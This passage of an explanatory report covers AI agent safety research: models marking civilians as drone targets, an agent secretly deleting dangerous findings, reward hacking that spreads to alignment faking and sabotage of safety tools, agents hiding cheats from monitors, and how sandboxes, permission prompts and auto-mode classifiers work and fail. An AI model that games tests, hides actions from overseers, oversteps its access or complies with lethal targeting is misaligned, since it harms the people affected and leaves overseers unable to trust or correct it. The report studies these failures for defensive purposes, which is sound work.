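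The third test used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school on February 28, 2026, and more than 150 people died, most of them children. The photographs dated from 2024 and 2025, by which time a wall had separated the school from the compound for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The test did not establish that any of these models played a part in the strike.

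In all three tests, the harm began with the user's request, whereas in the robot test the models themselves chose to shoot. A model can do well at one kind of test and badly at the other. Opus 5.5 never shot anyone as a robot, but it marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests about the drone images, according to NDTV. The targets it marked included ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians.

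RoboHarm, a test by the company Robocurve that used real robot arms, found a similar readiness to comply. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. When the task was to stab a baby doll, Fable refused all 20 times and Astra never refused. The doll task was the only one whose instruction named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show which of these led Fable to refuse.

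Vals found that models often dropped their objections when the researchers told them the exercise was a game. The table combines figures from NDTV and a Russian news article, CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026).

| Model | What Vals counted | Plain request | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked at least one target | 6% | 92% |
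| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked at least one target | 36% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marked the school in Minab | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Three OpenAI models | Marked the school in Minab | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |

The school figures in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* help to separate willingness from ability. The OpenAI models marked the school in 0% of runs on plain requests, but in 28% to 41% of runs once they believed, or at least accepted, that it was a game. Their large apparent advantage over Opus at telling a school from a barracks on plain requests therefore came partly from unwillingness to mark targets at all. Opus was already willing, so the game claim made almost no difference to its result.

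A model could have sound values and still fall for this claim, because it has no way to check what the user tells it. It can, however, take the cost of a mistake into account. Let q be the probability that the images are real, H the harm of helping if they are, and B the benefit of helping if they are not. Helping is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)B > qH

If a wrongly marked person could die, H might be 10,000 times B. The model should then refuse unless it is more than 99.99% sure that the images are from a game, and a user's word can't justify that much confidence. Opus 5.5 reasoned similarly in one refusal, objecting that the images were too realistic for it to rule out real use. But when the researchers restyled the images to look like game graphics, its refusal rate in one test sequence fell from about 90% to about 20%.

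The game claim and the robot test's simulation notice had opposite effects, though the models were told in both cases that nobody would be hurt. The game claim may have given the models a reason to satisfy a user who wanted targets, whereas GPT-5.6 had no request to satisfy in the robot test and may have taken the notice as a sign that someone was judging its choices. If so, developers can't assume that models will always behave better, or always behave worse, when they suspect a situation isn't real.

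Models sometimes changed their behaviour only after seeing the consequences, which offers little protection when the first mistake kills someone. In one run of the strike test, Opus 5.5 helped to identify four adults, who were either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children before explosives hit them. It then refused to continue and wrote that it was troubled not to have stopped sooner.

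### The change between Claude models

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to the satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The images include a real military compound, so marking a target isn't necessarily an error, and the rise mainly shows that Opus 5.5 is more willing to do the task. Vals suggests that the constitution Anthropic published on January 21, 2026 may be responsible. The earlier version emphasised peacefulness, and the researchers found that the new one does not.

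The timing fits this explanation, but many others would fit too. Opus 5.5 also had newer training data and may have been better at reading satellite images. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%, so a model's willingness can change a lot for reasons unrelated to Claude's constitution. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, one on each constitution, keep everything else the same and compare their responses. Only Anthropic could run that test, and its spokesperson did not directly answer questions about the revision's effect.

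If Vals is right, the result would support Kutasov and colleagues' view that a constitution influences how a model behaves in situations the training examples don't cover. It would also mean that removing an emphasis from the constitution can make the model less restrained in a domain the constitution's writers may not have had in mind.

Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". Its spokesperson said that the examples clearly broke the company's rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that current models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The company had started work on more safeguards before the report appeared and was expanding its testing. The spokesperson added that Vals had tested image recognition, not a military operation. This does limit the findings, because Vals left out legal checks and human review and did not judge whether the targets were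 correct. But it doesn't explain why the models complied with requests that Anthropic prohibits. Automatic filters didn't block any of the requests either, although the same companies use them to block requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Harm from moral conviction

Training a model to care about ethics creates a further risk that it will do harm because it judges the act to be right. Gemini's defence of shooting the attacker is one example. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) studied another in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, where models played autonomous research agents that had made a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. Each agent had to send its organisation a report and could send no other message. The instructions mentioned that reports often leaked to the military but did not describe any finding as dangerous, so the agent had to judge that for itself.

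GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the result and did not report it. In one episode, it destroyed the only copy of a method for quickly factoring large numbers, which could break much of today's encryption, and reported only the routine findings. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted a finding, and when they did, they always told the organisation.

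GPT-5.6 destroyed work that belonged to others, though a person might admire its apparent motive. Because it hid the deletion, nobody could check whether its judgement was sound. Many of the findings also had beneficial uses. An agent with the same concern could have withheld the details and said so. The instructions made this harder by allowing only one message through a leaky channel, much as the 2025 blackmail scenario ruled out harmless alternatives. But the other models faced the same restriction and were open about what they had done.

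The same problem arises in a more ordinary setting when an agent reports its user to the authorities. Suppose an agent keeps the accounts of 100,000 firms, of which 100 are committing serious fraud, and it recognises 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspects only 1% of the honest firms. If it reports every suspicion to the police, it will correctly report 90 firms and falsely accuse 999. Only about 8% of its accusations will be right, although its judgement of each firm is fairly accurate. A human accountant's mistake harms one client, but a widely used model repeats its mistake wherever it is used. Someone could also plant false documents to provoke a report.

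The agent's behaviour also depends on which ethical theory it follows. A rule against killing and a policy of minimising total harm both forbid shooting the peaceful protester, but the policy may allow killing the man beating the worker, because that could save an innocent life. The policy is also much harder to follow, because the agent must correctly estimate how badly the worker will be hurt, whether help will arrive and whether a warning would be enough. An error in any of these estimates can lead the agent to kill someone needlessly.

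### Deference and independent refusal

One response is to train agents to defer to people, so that an agent's mistaken conviction does no harm. But deference can be dangerous when the people in charge are the ones causing harm. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2026) points out that society wants AI systems to follow instructions, obey the law, prevent catastrophes, avoid concentrating power and submit to retraining, and that they can't always do all of these at once. His scenarios involve systems far more capable than today's, but he thinks the scenarios could become real within ten years.

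In the first scenario, a general controls a force of autonomous vehicles and drones through an AI system. He claims that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders the system to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon and to disperse protesters. A fully deferential system would carry out a military coup. Soldiers can refuse such an order, and a general who needs thousands of them has to take that into account. Replacing them with machines that always obey removes this check. This is the main argument for independent refusal, and it becomes stronger as AI systems take over more work that once required people's cooperation.

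Having the system refuse illegal orders requires somebody to decide what is illegal. In Davidson's second version, the general presents a genuine memorandum stating that the deployment is lawful. It comes from the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. The system finds the legal reasoning unsound but doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. It must either obey and possibly assist a coup, or refuse and place its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate human authority.

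The case for deference is that the system could just as easily be wrong. It has only part of the evidence, people can't yet verify its judgement, and every copy of it may share the same error. Courts and voters can hold an official to account for a bad decision, and others can overrule it. People lose the ability to correct an AI system's bad decisions if it overrules them whenever it is confident. The argument is strongest for retraining, which is another of Davidson's hard cases. A system that resists retraining because it is confident in its values prevents people from correcting those values if they are mistaken.

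Much of the disagreement is easier to handle if developers separate refusing from intervening. A system that declines to deploy the force leaves the decision with people, who can ask a court, consult other commanders or look for another way. If it deleted the general's files or took over his command, it would be exercising power itself. Developers could therefore train agents to refuse openly when an order appears gravely wrong, explain why, and otherwise take no action against the people in charge. Under that policy, the research agent would disclose what it had withheld, and the accounting agent would raise its suspicion with the firm and stop helping with the suspect transactions.

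Under this policy, an agent's refusal can itself do harm. An agent that merely declines to help may leave a victim unprotected, as the robot would if it did nothing about the beating. In a real emergency, a mistaken refusal to deploy troops could lead to deaths. And if a military depends entirely on one AI system, the system can veto the government's decisions by refusing to carry them out.

In Davidson's third scenario, a system receives a fully lawful order to combine control of an automated military, which thousands of officers had shared, into a single terminal. Anyone who held the terminal, including a thief, could then direct the entire force. Because the order is lawful, a rule against illegal orders would not stop the system from building the terminal. Only an independent concern about concentrated power would, and developers would have to decide in advance how strong that concern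 should be and whose lawful orders it may override.

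## What weakens trained behaviour

An agent may not act on the values its developers chose for it. Developers usually keep training a model after its ethical training, and the later rewards may favour different conduct. An agent that behaves well on easy tasks may also take a harmful shortcut when honest methods keep failing. Both problems contribute to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

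### How rewarding results teaches cheating

Much of an agent's reinforcement learning relies on automatic checks of its results. In a programming task, for example, the agent earns a point if its code passes a set of tests. It can earn that point by fixing the program, but it may also be able to earn it by altering the tests or writing code that just returns the expected answers. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore warns that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that score well.

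Training on many hard tasks can turn rare, accidental cheating into a habit, even in a model with no prior inclination to cheat. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a hard task and gets a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Nine honest attempts fail, and one attempt passes by cheating. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the group average, which here is 0.1. The cheating attempt scores 0.9 above the average and each honest attempt scores 0.1 below it, so the training makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

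Catching some of the cheats may not be enough. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt passes, d the chance that a checker catches a cheat, and c the penalty for a caught cheat. If an undetected cheat earns one point, cheating pays better on average when

(1 − d) − dc > p

Suppose an agent earns one point for passing a task and loses one point if the checker catches it cheating. If the checker catches a quarter of the cheats, cheating earns 0.5 points on average. Honest work earns an average of 0.9 points on a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, but only 0.1 on a task that it solves 10% of the time, so the incentive to cheat is greatest on the hardest tasks.

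Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents that use tools, also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model wrote a rationale for its action, often treating the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

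### How cheating spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, that a model's habit of cheating on programming tests can spread to other behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints on how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

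The researchers had not trained or instructed the model to deceive anyone, but it began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with fictional criminals and pretend to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown. It then answered that its goal was to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it tried to sabotage the work by producing a weak tool for detecting misalignment. The sabotage is especially worrying because developers increasingly use models in their own research.

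Ordinary safety training, which rewards the responses that people prefer, fixed only part of the problem. The model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work, so an evaluator who tested it only in chat would have missed the misalignment. Hryszko, who summarises the study, says up to 70% of the misalignment persisted through this training.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. It changes the instructions the model sees during training so that they permit the shortcut, which is meant to stop the cheating from spreading into other misconduct. Hryszko reports that it reduced this spread by 75–90%. For example, if a model misbehaved in 20% of tests after learning to cheat, ordinary safety training could leave that rate as high as 14%, whereas inoculation prompting would have kept it between 2% and 5%.

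Strict warnings against cheating led to far more misalignment. The theory is that a model that cheats despite a warning learns to link cheating with wider wrongdoing and carries this link into other situations. If the instructions allow the shortcut, taking it breaks no rule, so the link should be weaker. The Decoder says that Anthropic already uses instructions of this kind.

The timing of the permission may matter. Jose and Stastny's documents also presented reward hacking as acceptable, but they gave no such protection. An instruction is in the model's context every time it takes the shortcut, whereas a belief from earlier training may not affect what it does at that moment. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and methods.

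Bad behaviour learned in one task does not seem to spread inevitably to others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also reports training models in programming environments that rewarded cheating, after which extreme misalignment on unrelated questions stayed near zero. The environments came from a study by Yudelson and colleagues, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, whose title reports a similar outcome. However, in further research that Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nobody has yet established which features of a model or its training determine whether learned cheating will spread.

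### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

The effects of Kutasov and colleagues' constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded similar conduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* covers the harder case, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was given a character and then rewarded for acting against it.

The character had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two rules have little to do with safety, but the original model rarely showed either preference, so they made it easy to measure how much of the character the model had learned and later lost.

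The researchers wrote three constitutions that contained the same rules but differed in the reasons they gave. One gave no reasons. Another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America, arguing for instance that honest answers give American workers an advantage over foreign competitors.

The training had three stages:

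1. The model trained on documents about the rules, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written.
2. It went through supervised fine-tuning on its own answers, which the researchers produced and selected much as in deliberative alignment.
3. It went through reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether its answers followed the constitution.

Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and they gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests. But as agents, they cheated about as often as the original model on one set of difficult programming tasks. In the agentic misalignment tests, two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original did.

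The first kind of opposing training rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind had risen from 8% to 82%. The models with a trained character were at 60% at that point, but by step 120 their rate was about the same as the original model's.

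Continuing to reward the model for following its constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65% by step 120. The rule against harm may not have caused the delay, because a model whose constitution left out that rule changed about as slowly.

The models had not forgotten their rules, but in 92% of their harmful answers they reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. In the case that gave the paper its title, a model dismissed a prison-style blade as "just a small weapon". Another, asked about using stolen credit cards, reasoned that the rule covered physical harm and that this crime was not violent.

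The constitutions had tried to prevent this by stating that a harmful request stays harmful however someone phrases it. One of them added that only OpenAI could grant exceptions, however compelling the argument. Putting the constitution back in the instructions after the opposing training did not bring harmful answers close to their original level. Clear drafting therefore gives little protection when a model has a strong incentive to reinterpret the text. The rationalising does help developers in one way, because a monitor can read it and flag a model that keeps explaining away its rules.

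The second kind of opposing training used programming environments that rewarded cheating. The researchers then measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a trained character learned to cheat too. About a quarter of the training still rewarded them for following the constitution, including its rule against gaming a measure, but this did not reduce their cheating. They had practised the rule only in single answers to questions, and this did not carry over to long programming tasks.

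On one of the two sets of tasks, three monitoring models also flagged fewer of their cheats than of the original model's. The researchers think this was because these models tended to cheat on tasks where cheating is harder to see. The models may have done so by accident rather than to hide their cheating, but a developer would have the same difficulty catching it either way.

Some of the trained character survived in areas that the opposing rewards did not cover. After all the models had learned to cheat at programming, those with a trained character still cheated about half as often as the original on short writing tasks with exploitable scoring. After the first kind of opposing training, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while those with a trained character barely changed. But all the models took more harmful actions in the agentic misalignment tests after learning to answer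 disguised requests, so the protection was incomplete.

None of the three constitutions held up consistently better than the others. This suggests that adding just any reason is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that good reasons are useless, because loyalty to a country is an odd reason not to hurt people. The result appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explaining the values behind rules makes a model less likely to twist them. It also appears to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' view that reasons help, but they trained on detailed ethical reasoning about particular dilemmas. Each character in the new study was also trained only once, on a single model of 20 billion parameters.

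The opposing rewards were far stronger than most developers would create by accident. Disguised requests made up half of the first kind of training, and every programming environment in the second could reward cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how fast ordinary training would weaken a trained character. But a small share of contradictory examples can also matter, as Baines and colleagues found when they changed 2% of theirs.

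### Bad tendencies that survive filtering

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested whether deleting harmful actions from training data works when the data consists of examples of agents at work. Dixit used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write about 1,000 examples in which an agent overstepped while completing an ordinary task. In one, an agent analysing students' quiz results took processing time from an unrelated printer service.

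Dixit then had Gemini create a filtered set by removing the harmful steps, and write a separate set that was harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set, then ran each copy 1,000 times through a version of the 2025 test in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public collection of tool use | 7.3% |
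| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Filtering made almost no difference. Dixit attributes this to phantom transfer, in which a tendency passes from the model that writes the data to the model that learns from it, even though no single example openly expresses it. The model writing the data was told to produce an agent that oversteps, which may have influenced its choice of tools or the order of the steps throughout. A search for suspicious tool names found none. Earlier experiments found similar transfer of preselected traits, in one case through plain sequences of numbers.

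Fine-tuning on the filtered set raised the original rate of leaks by 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning on examples that were harmless from the start raised it by about 11. Roughly half of the increase therefore occurred without any harmful instructions, perhaps because fine-tuning on almost any new task can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The remaining 9 points or so are better evidence of phantom transfer.

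Even that half has another possible explanation. The filter's instructions told Gemini to delete both harmful steps and steps in which the agent checked its own permissions. Filtering may therefore have removed some useful caution from the examples, which could have cancelled out any benefit of removing the harmful steps.

The results for blackmail are much weaker. The rate rose from 0.6% to 1.7% with the harmful examples and 2.6% with the filtered ones, and the increase to 1.7% could be due to chance. Tests for other forms of scheming found nothing in any version. Dixit also used only one model and a single prompt for each scenario. The model was trained by imitation, with no reasoning between the steps, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning.

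The practical lesson for developers is to be careful about where data comes from as well as what it contains. In this experiment, writing new harmless examples led to fewer leaks than cleaning up harmful ones, and using a different model to write the examples also changed the result.

### Pressure during a task

A model's behaviour can also deteriorate without further training. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 tasks in which an agent has a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. On average, the models chose the harmful method in 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% under pressure.

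OpenAI's o3, the model that looked safest at the start, chose the harmful method in 2.2% of cases without pressure and 10.5% under maximum pressure. When the researchers also gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, the rate reached 40.3%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 12.2% to 47.1% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name. The researchers had told the models what the tool would do under either name. Sehwag and Siegel conclude that many models were avoiding alarming words and not thinking much about consequences.

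These were 2025 models, and the rates, like those in the blackmail test, measure how models chose between harm and failure. Real work sometimes involves that choice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally created such a choice when it misconfigured a test of hacking skill, making it impossible to solve. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model kept going until it tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems through a service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. The model did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

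### How often current agents cheat

That case came from a wider review in which AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests. These tests require a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated systems, within stated limits. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if the rules forbid it or it lies outside the task. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in at least some runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another model to find the attempts and treats its counts as minimums.

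More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly influence how much it cheats. That is mildly encouraging, because developers can change how they train a model. But AISI points out that other evaluators reported this behaviour more than a year ago and developers have still not removed it.

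Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures cheating on more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that each version of a scenario runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

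The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with results that UA.News reported in December 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
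| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models have cheating rates ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing who made a model is not enough to predict how often it will cheat. The lowest rates can also be misleading, because an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheated very rarely in all of them, or that it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others. If a company's work resembled that one scenario, its agent would cheat much more often than the average.

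Cheating rates vary a great deal depending on the test. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, the best result of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%, and Grok's 78% was the highest rate IT Brew gives. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least 39% of the time, although OpenAI's models did best in Gray Swan's test. Newer model versions may explain part of this difference, and the two tests may also define cheating differently. The finding that Opus 5.5 cheats far less than Grok is better supported than any single percentage, because both tests agree on it.

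### Reducing the reward for cheating

The most direct remedy is to remove opportunities to cheat. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. Such changes limit the model from outside and don't make it more honest. If they are used in training, however, fewer cheats should earn a reward, so the model should have less chance to learn the habit. Developers can only close the loopholes they know about.

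Developers can also use a monitor to look for cheating and penalise whatever it finds. *It's Just a Small Weapon* cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers used the monitor's results in training, the agent learned to hide its intentions.

The earlier formula helps to explain why. Suppose that two ways of cheating both pass the tests, and that the monitor catches 80% of one kind and 10% of the other. If an undetected cheat earns one point and a detected cheat loses one, the first kind loses 0.6 points on average and the second earns 0.8. Training then discourages the kind the monitor usually catches and rewards the kind it usually misses. The number of detected cheats falls, so training appears to be reducing cheating.

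The same danger would apply to a detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. That activity might be harder to disguise, but training would still favour any form of cheating that the detector missed. A developer would need at least one other detector, kept out of training, to tell whether the cheating had stopped or was only hidden. *It's Just a Small Weapon* took a similar precaution by giving no rewards or penalties for the content of the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning.

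Reading a model's reasoning has limits even when nobody has trained the model to hide it. AISI found that models often cheated without writing anything about it, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

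Telling an agent not to cheat takes much less effort. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep the tendency under control. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning. Anthropic's finding that strict warnings made matters worse concerned warnings given while a model was learning to cheat, so it doesn't count against giving such instructions after training. A developer could reasonably permit a shortcut in flawed training environments and forbid it once the agent is doing real work, provided tests confirm that the agent follows the new instruction.

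## How sandboxes and permission controls work, and how they failed in 2026

A trained agent may still take a harmful shortcut, so developers also limit what its commands can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which a Claude agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The agent was presumably still trying to deliver the report, but an automated check blocked the second command and prompted the user to decide what to do.

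Five layers of containment can apply to a command like this: file and process isolation, limits on network connections, restricted credentials, human approval, and an automated check. Some of these layers might not have stopped the report from being sent out.

### Isolation of files and processes

Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the agent can read and change files in its working folder but can't modify anything outside it. The limit also covers every program that a command starts, so the agent can't bypass it by running another program.

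This protects the rest of the computer from mistaken deletions and from an agent following planted instructions. It would not have kept the report private, because an agent must be able to read a file to deliver it.

File isolation relies on the operating system having no flaw that would let the agent out, and on the folder containing nothing the agent shouldn't see. Even then, it doesn't protect the folder itself. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with write access to a project can damage the project's code, although programmers who keep earlier versions can usually undo the damage.

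The main drawback of sandboxes is upkeep, since somebody has to configure each new tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that any work requiring access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

### Limits on network connections

In the same sandbox, every internet connection goes through a proxy, a separate server that passes requests only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. The file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with no network limit could send out any password it can read, and one with no file limit could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

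The proxy would have stopped the report unless the code-sharing site was on the approved list. Programmers use such sites all the time, so a programming agent's list may well include one. The list doesn't restrict what data the agent can send to an approved site.

Network limits work only if every approved destination is harmless however the agent uses it, and none of them forwards requests elsewhere. Neither condition held at OpenAI in July 2026.

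An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or download software, but its user can safely let it work with fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

### Credentials that open only what the task needs

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The cloud version of Claude Code keeps the real keys to a user's code repository outside the sandbox and gives the agent a limited credential instead. When the agent submits code, a proxy outside the sandbox attaches the real key only after checking the credential and confirming that the code is going to the agreed branch, a separate line of work within the project. A manipulated agent could still damage that branch, but it couldn't steal the key.

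If Claude had held a credential only for the internal drive, it could not have published the report from the user's account on the public site.

Permission controls depend on somebody knowing in advance what access a task needs, and on the agent being unable to find or create broader access. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other keys instead of asking. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, but an automated check caught the mismatch.

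Narrow credentials also interrupt work whenever a task needs more access than expected, which gives people a reason to grant too much at the start.

### Approval by a person and approval fatigue

Before auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. A person can catch what the other layers miss. For example, they may know that a report is confidential and notice that the agent is about to put it somewhere public. But someone has to stay at the keyboard, and read and understand each command before answering.

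People who see many permission prompts stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object when they stop to consider a proposal.

Anthropic tested their attention more directly in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

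The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall during a session, because they were the same throughout, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click anyway.

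Many users had already stopped relying on permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had created a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Sandboxing helps by giving users fewer prompts to answer. An 84% cut would reduce 60 prompts to about 10, so the user would answer all of them in the part of the session when they are more attentive. Even in that part, the testers caught only about one in six dangerous commands.

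### How auto mode decides

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, which here is a language model that judges whether a command may run. It handles a command in this order:

1. Rules that forbid an action, or that require a person's approval for it, apply first, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains.
2. Tools that can only read, edits inside the project, and actions covered by the user's narrower permissions go ahead. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
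3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If it still blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. If no user is available, the process ends.

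The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve a command, and removes tool outputs so that instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier. A separate detector scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent then tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine without this material whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

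The classifier has to decide what the user authorised, which is narrower than what might help the user. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Similarly, a request to upload the report to an internal drive doesn't authorise the agent to publish it. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, and an administrator can add the organisation's own storage and services.

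Some actions are meant to stay blocked even when the user asks for them. For example, to send code or secrets outside the organisation, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

This layer depends on a model's ability to infer consent from a conversation. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses the team examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A request to tidy a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

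The classifier also wrongly blocked about 4 in every 1,000 harmless actions. These errors rarely end a session, because the agent can usually try another approach. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### Harm through permitted channels

An agent needs some access to do its job, and it can misuse that access. Let N be the set of actions that the task needs, P the set that the limits permit, and H the set that can cause harm. The agent can do the task only if P contains all of N. The harmful actions still open to it therefore include everything in

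N ∩ H

that is, every action that the task needs and that can also cause harm. A perfect sandbox would reduce P to N, but cutting any further would make the task impossible.

Sandboxes and permission controls distinguish actions by features such as the tool, account and recipient. Alex's threat differed from a harmless message to the executive only in its wording, so no rule about tools or recipients could have blocked one and allowed the other.

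The firm could have narrowed the channel in several ways, each with a drawback:

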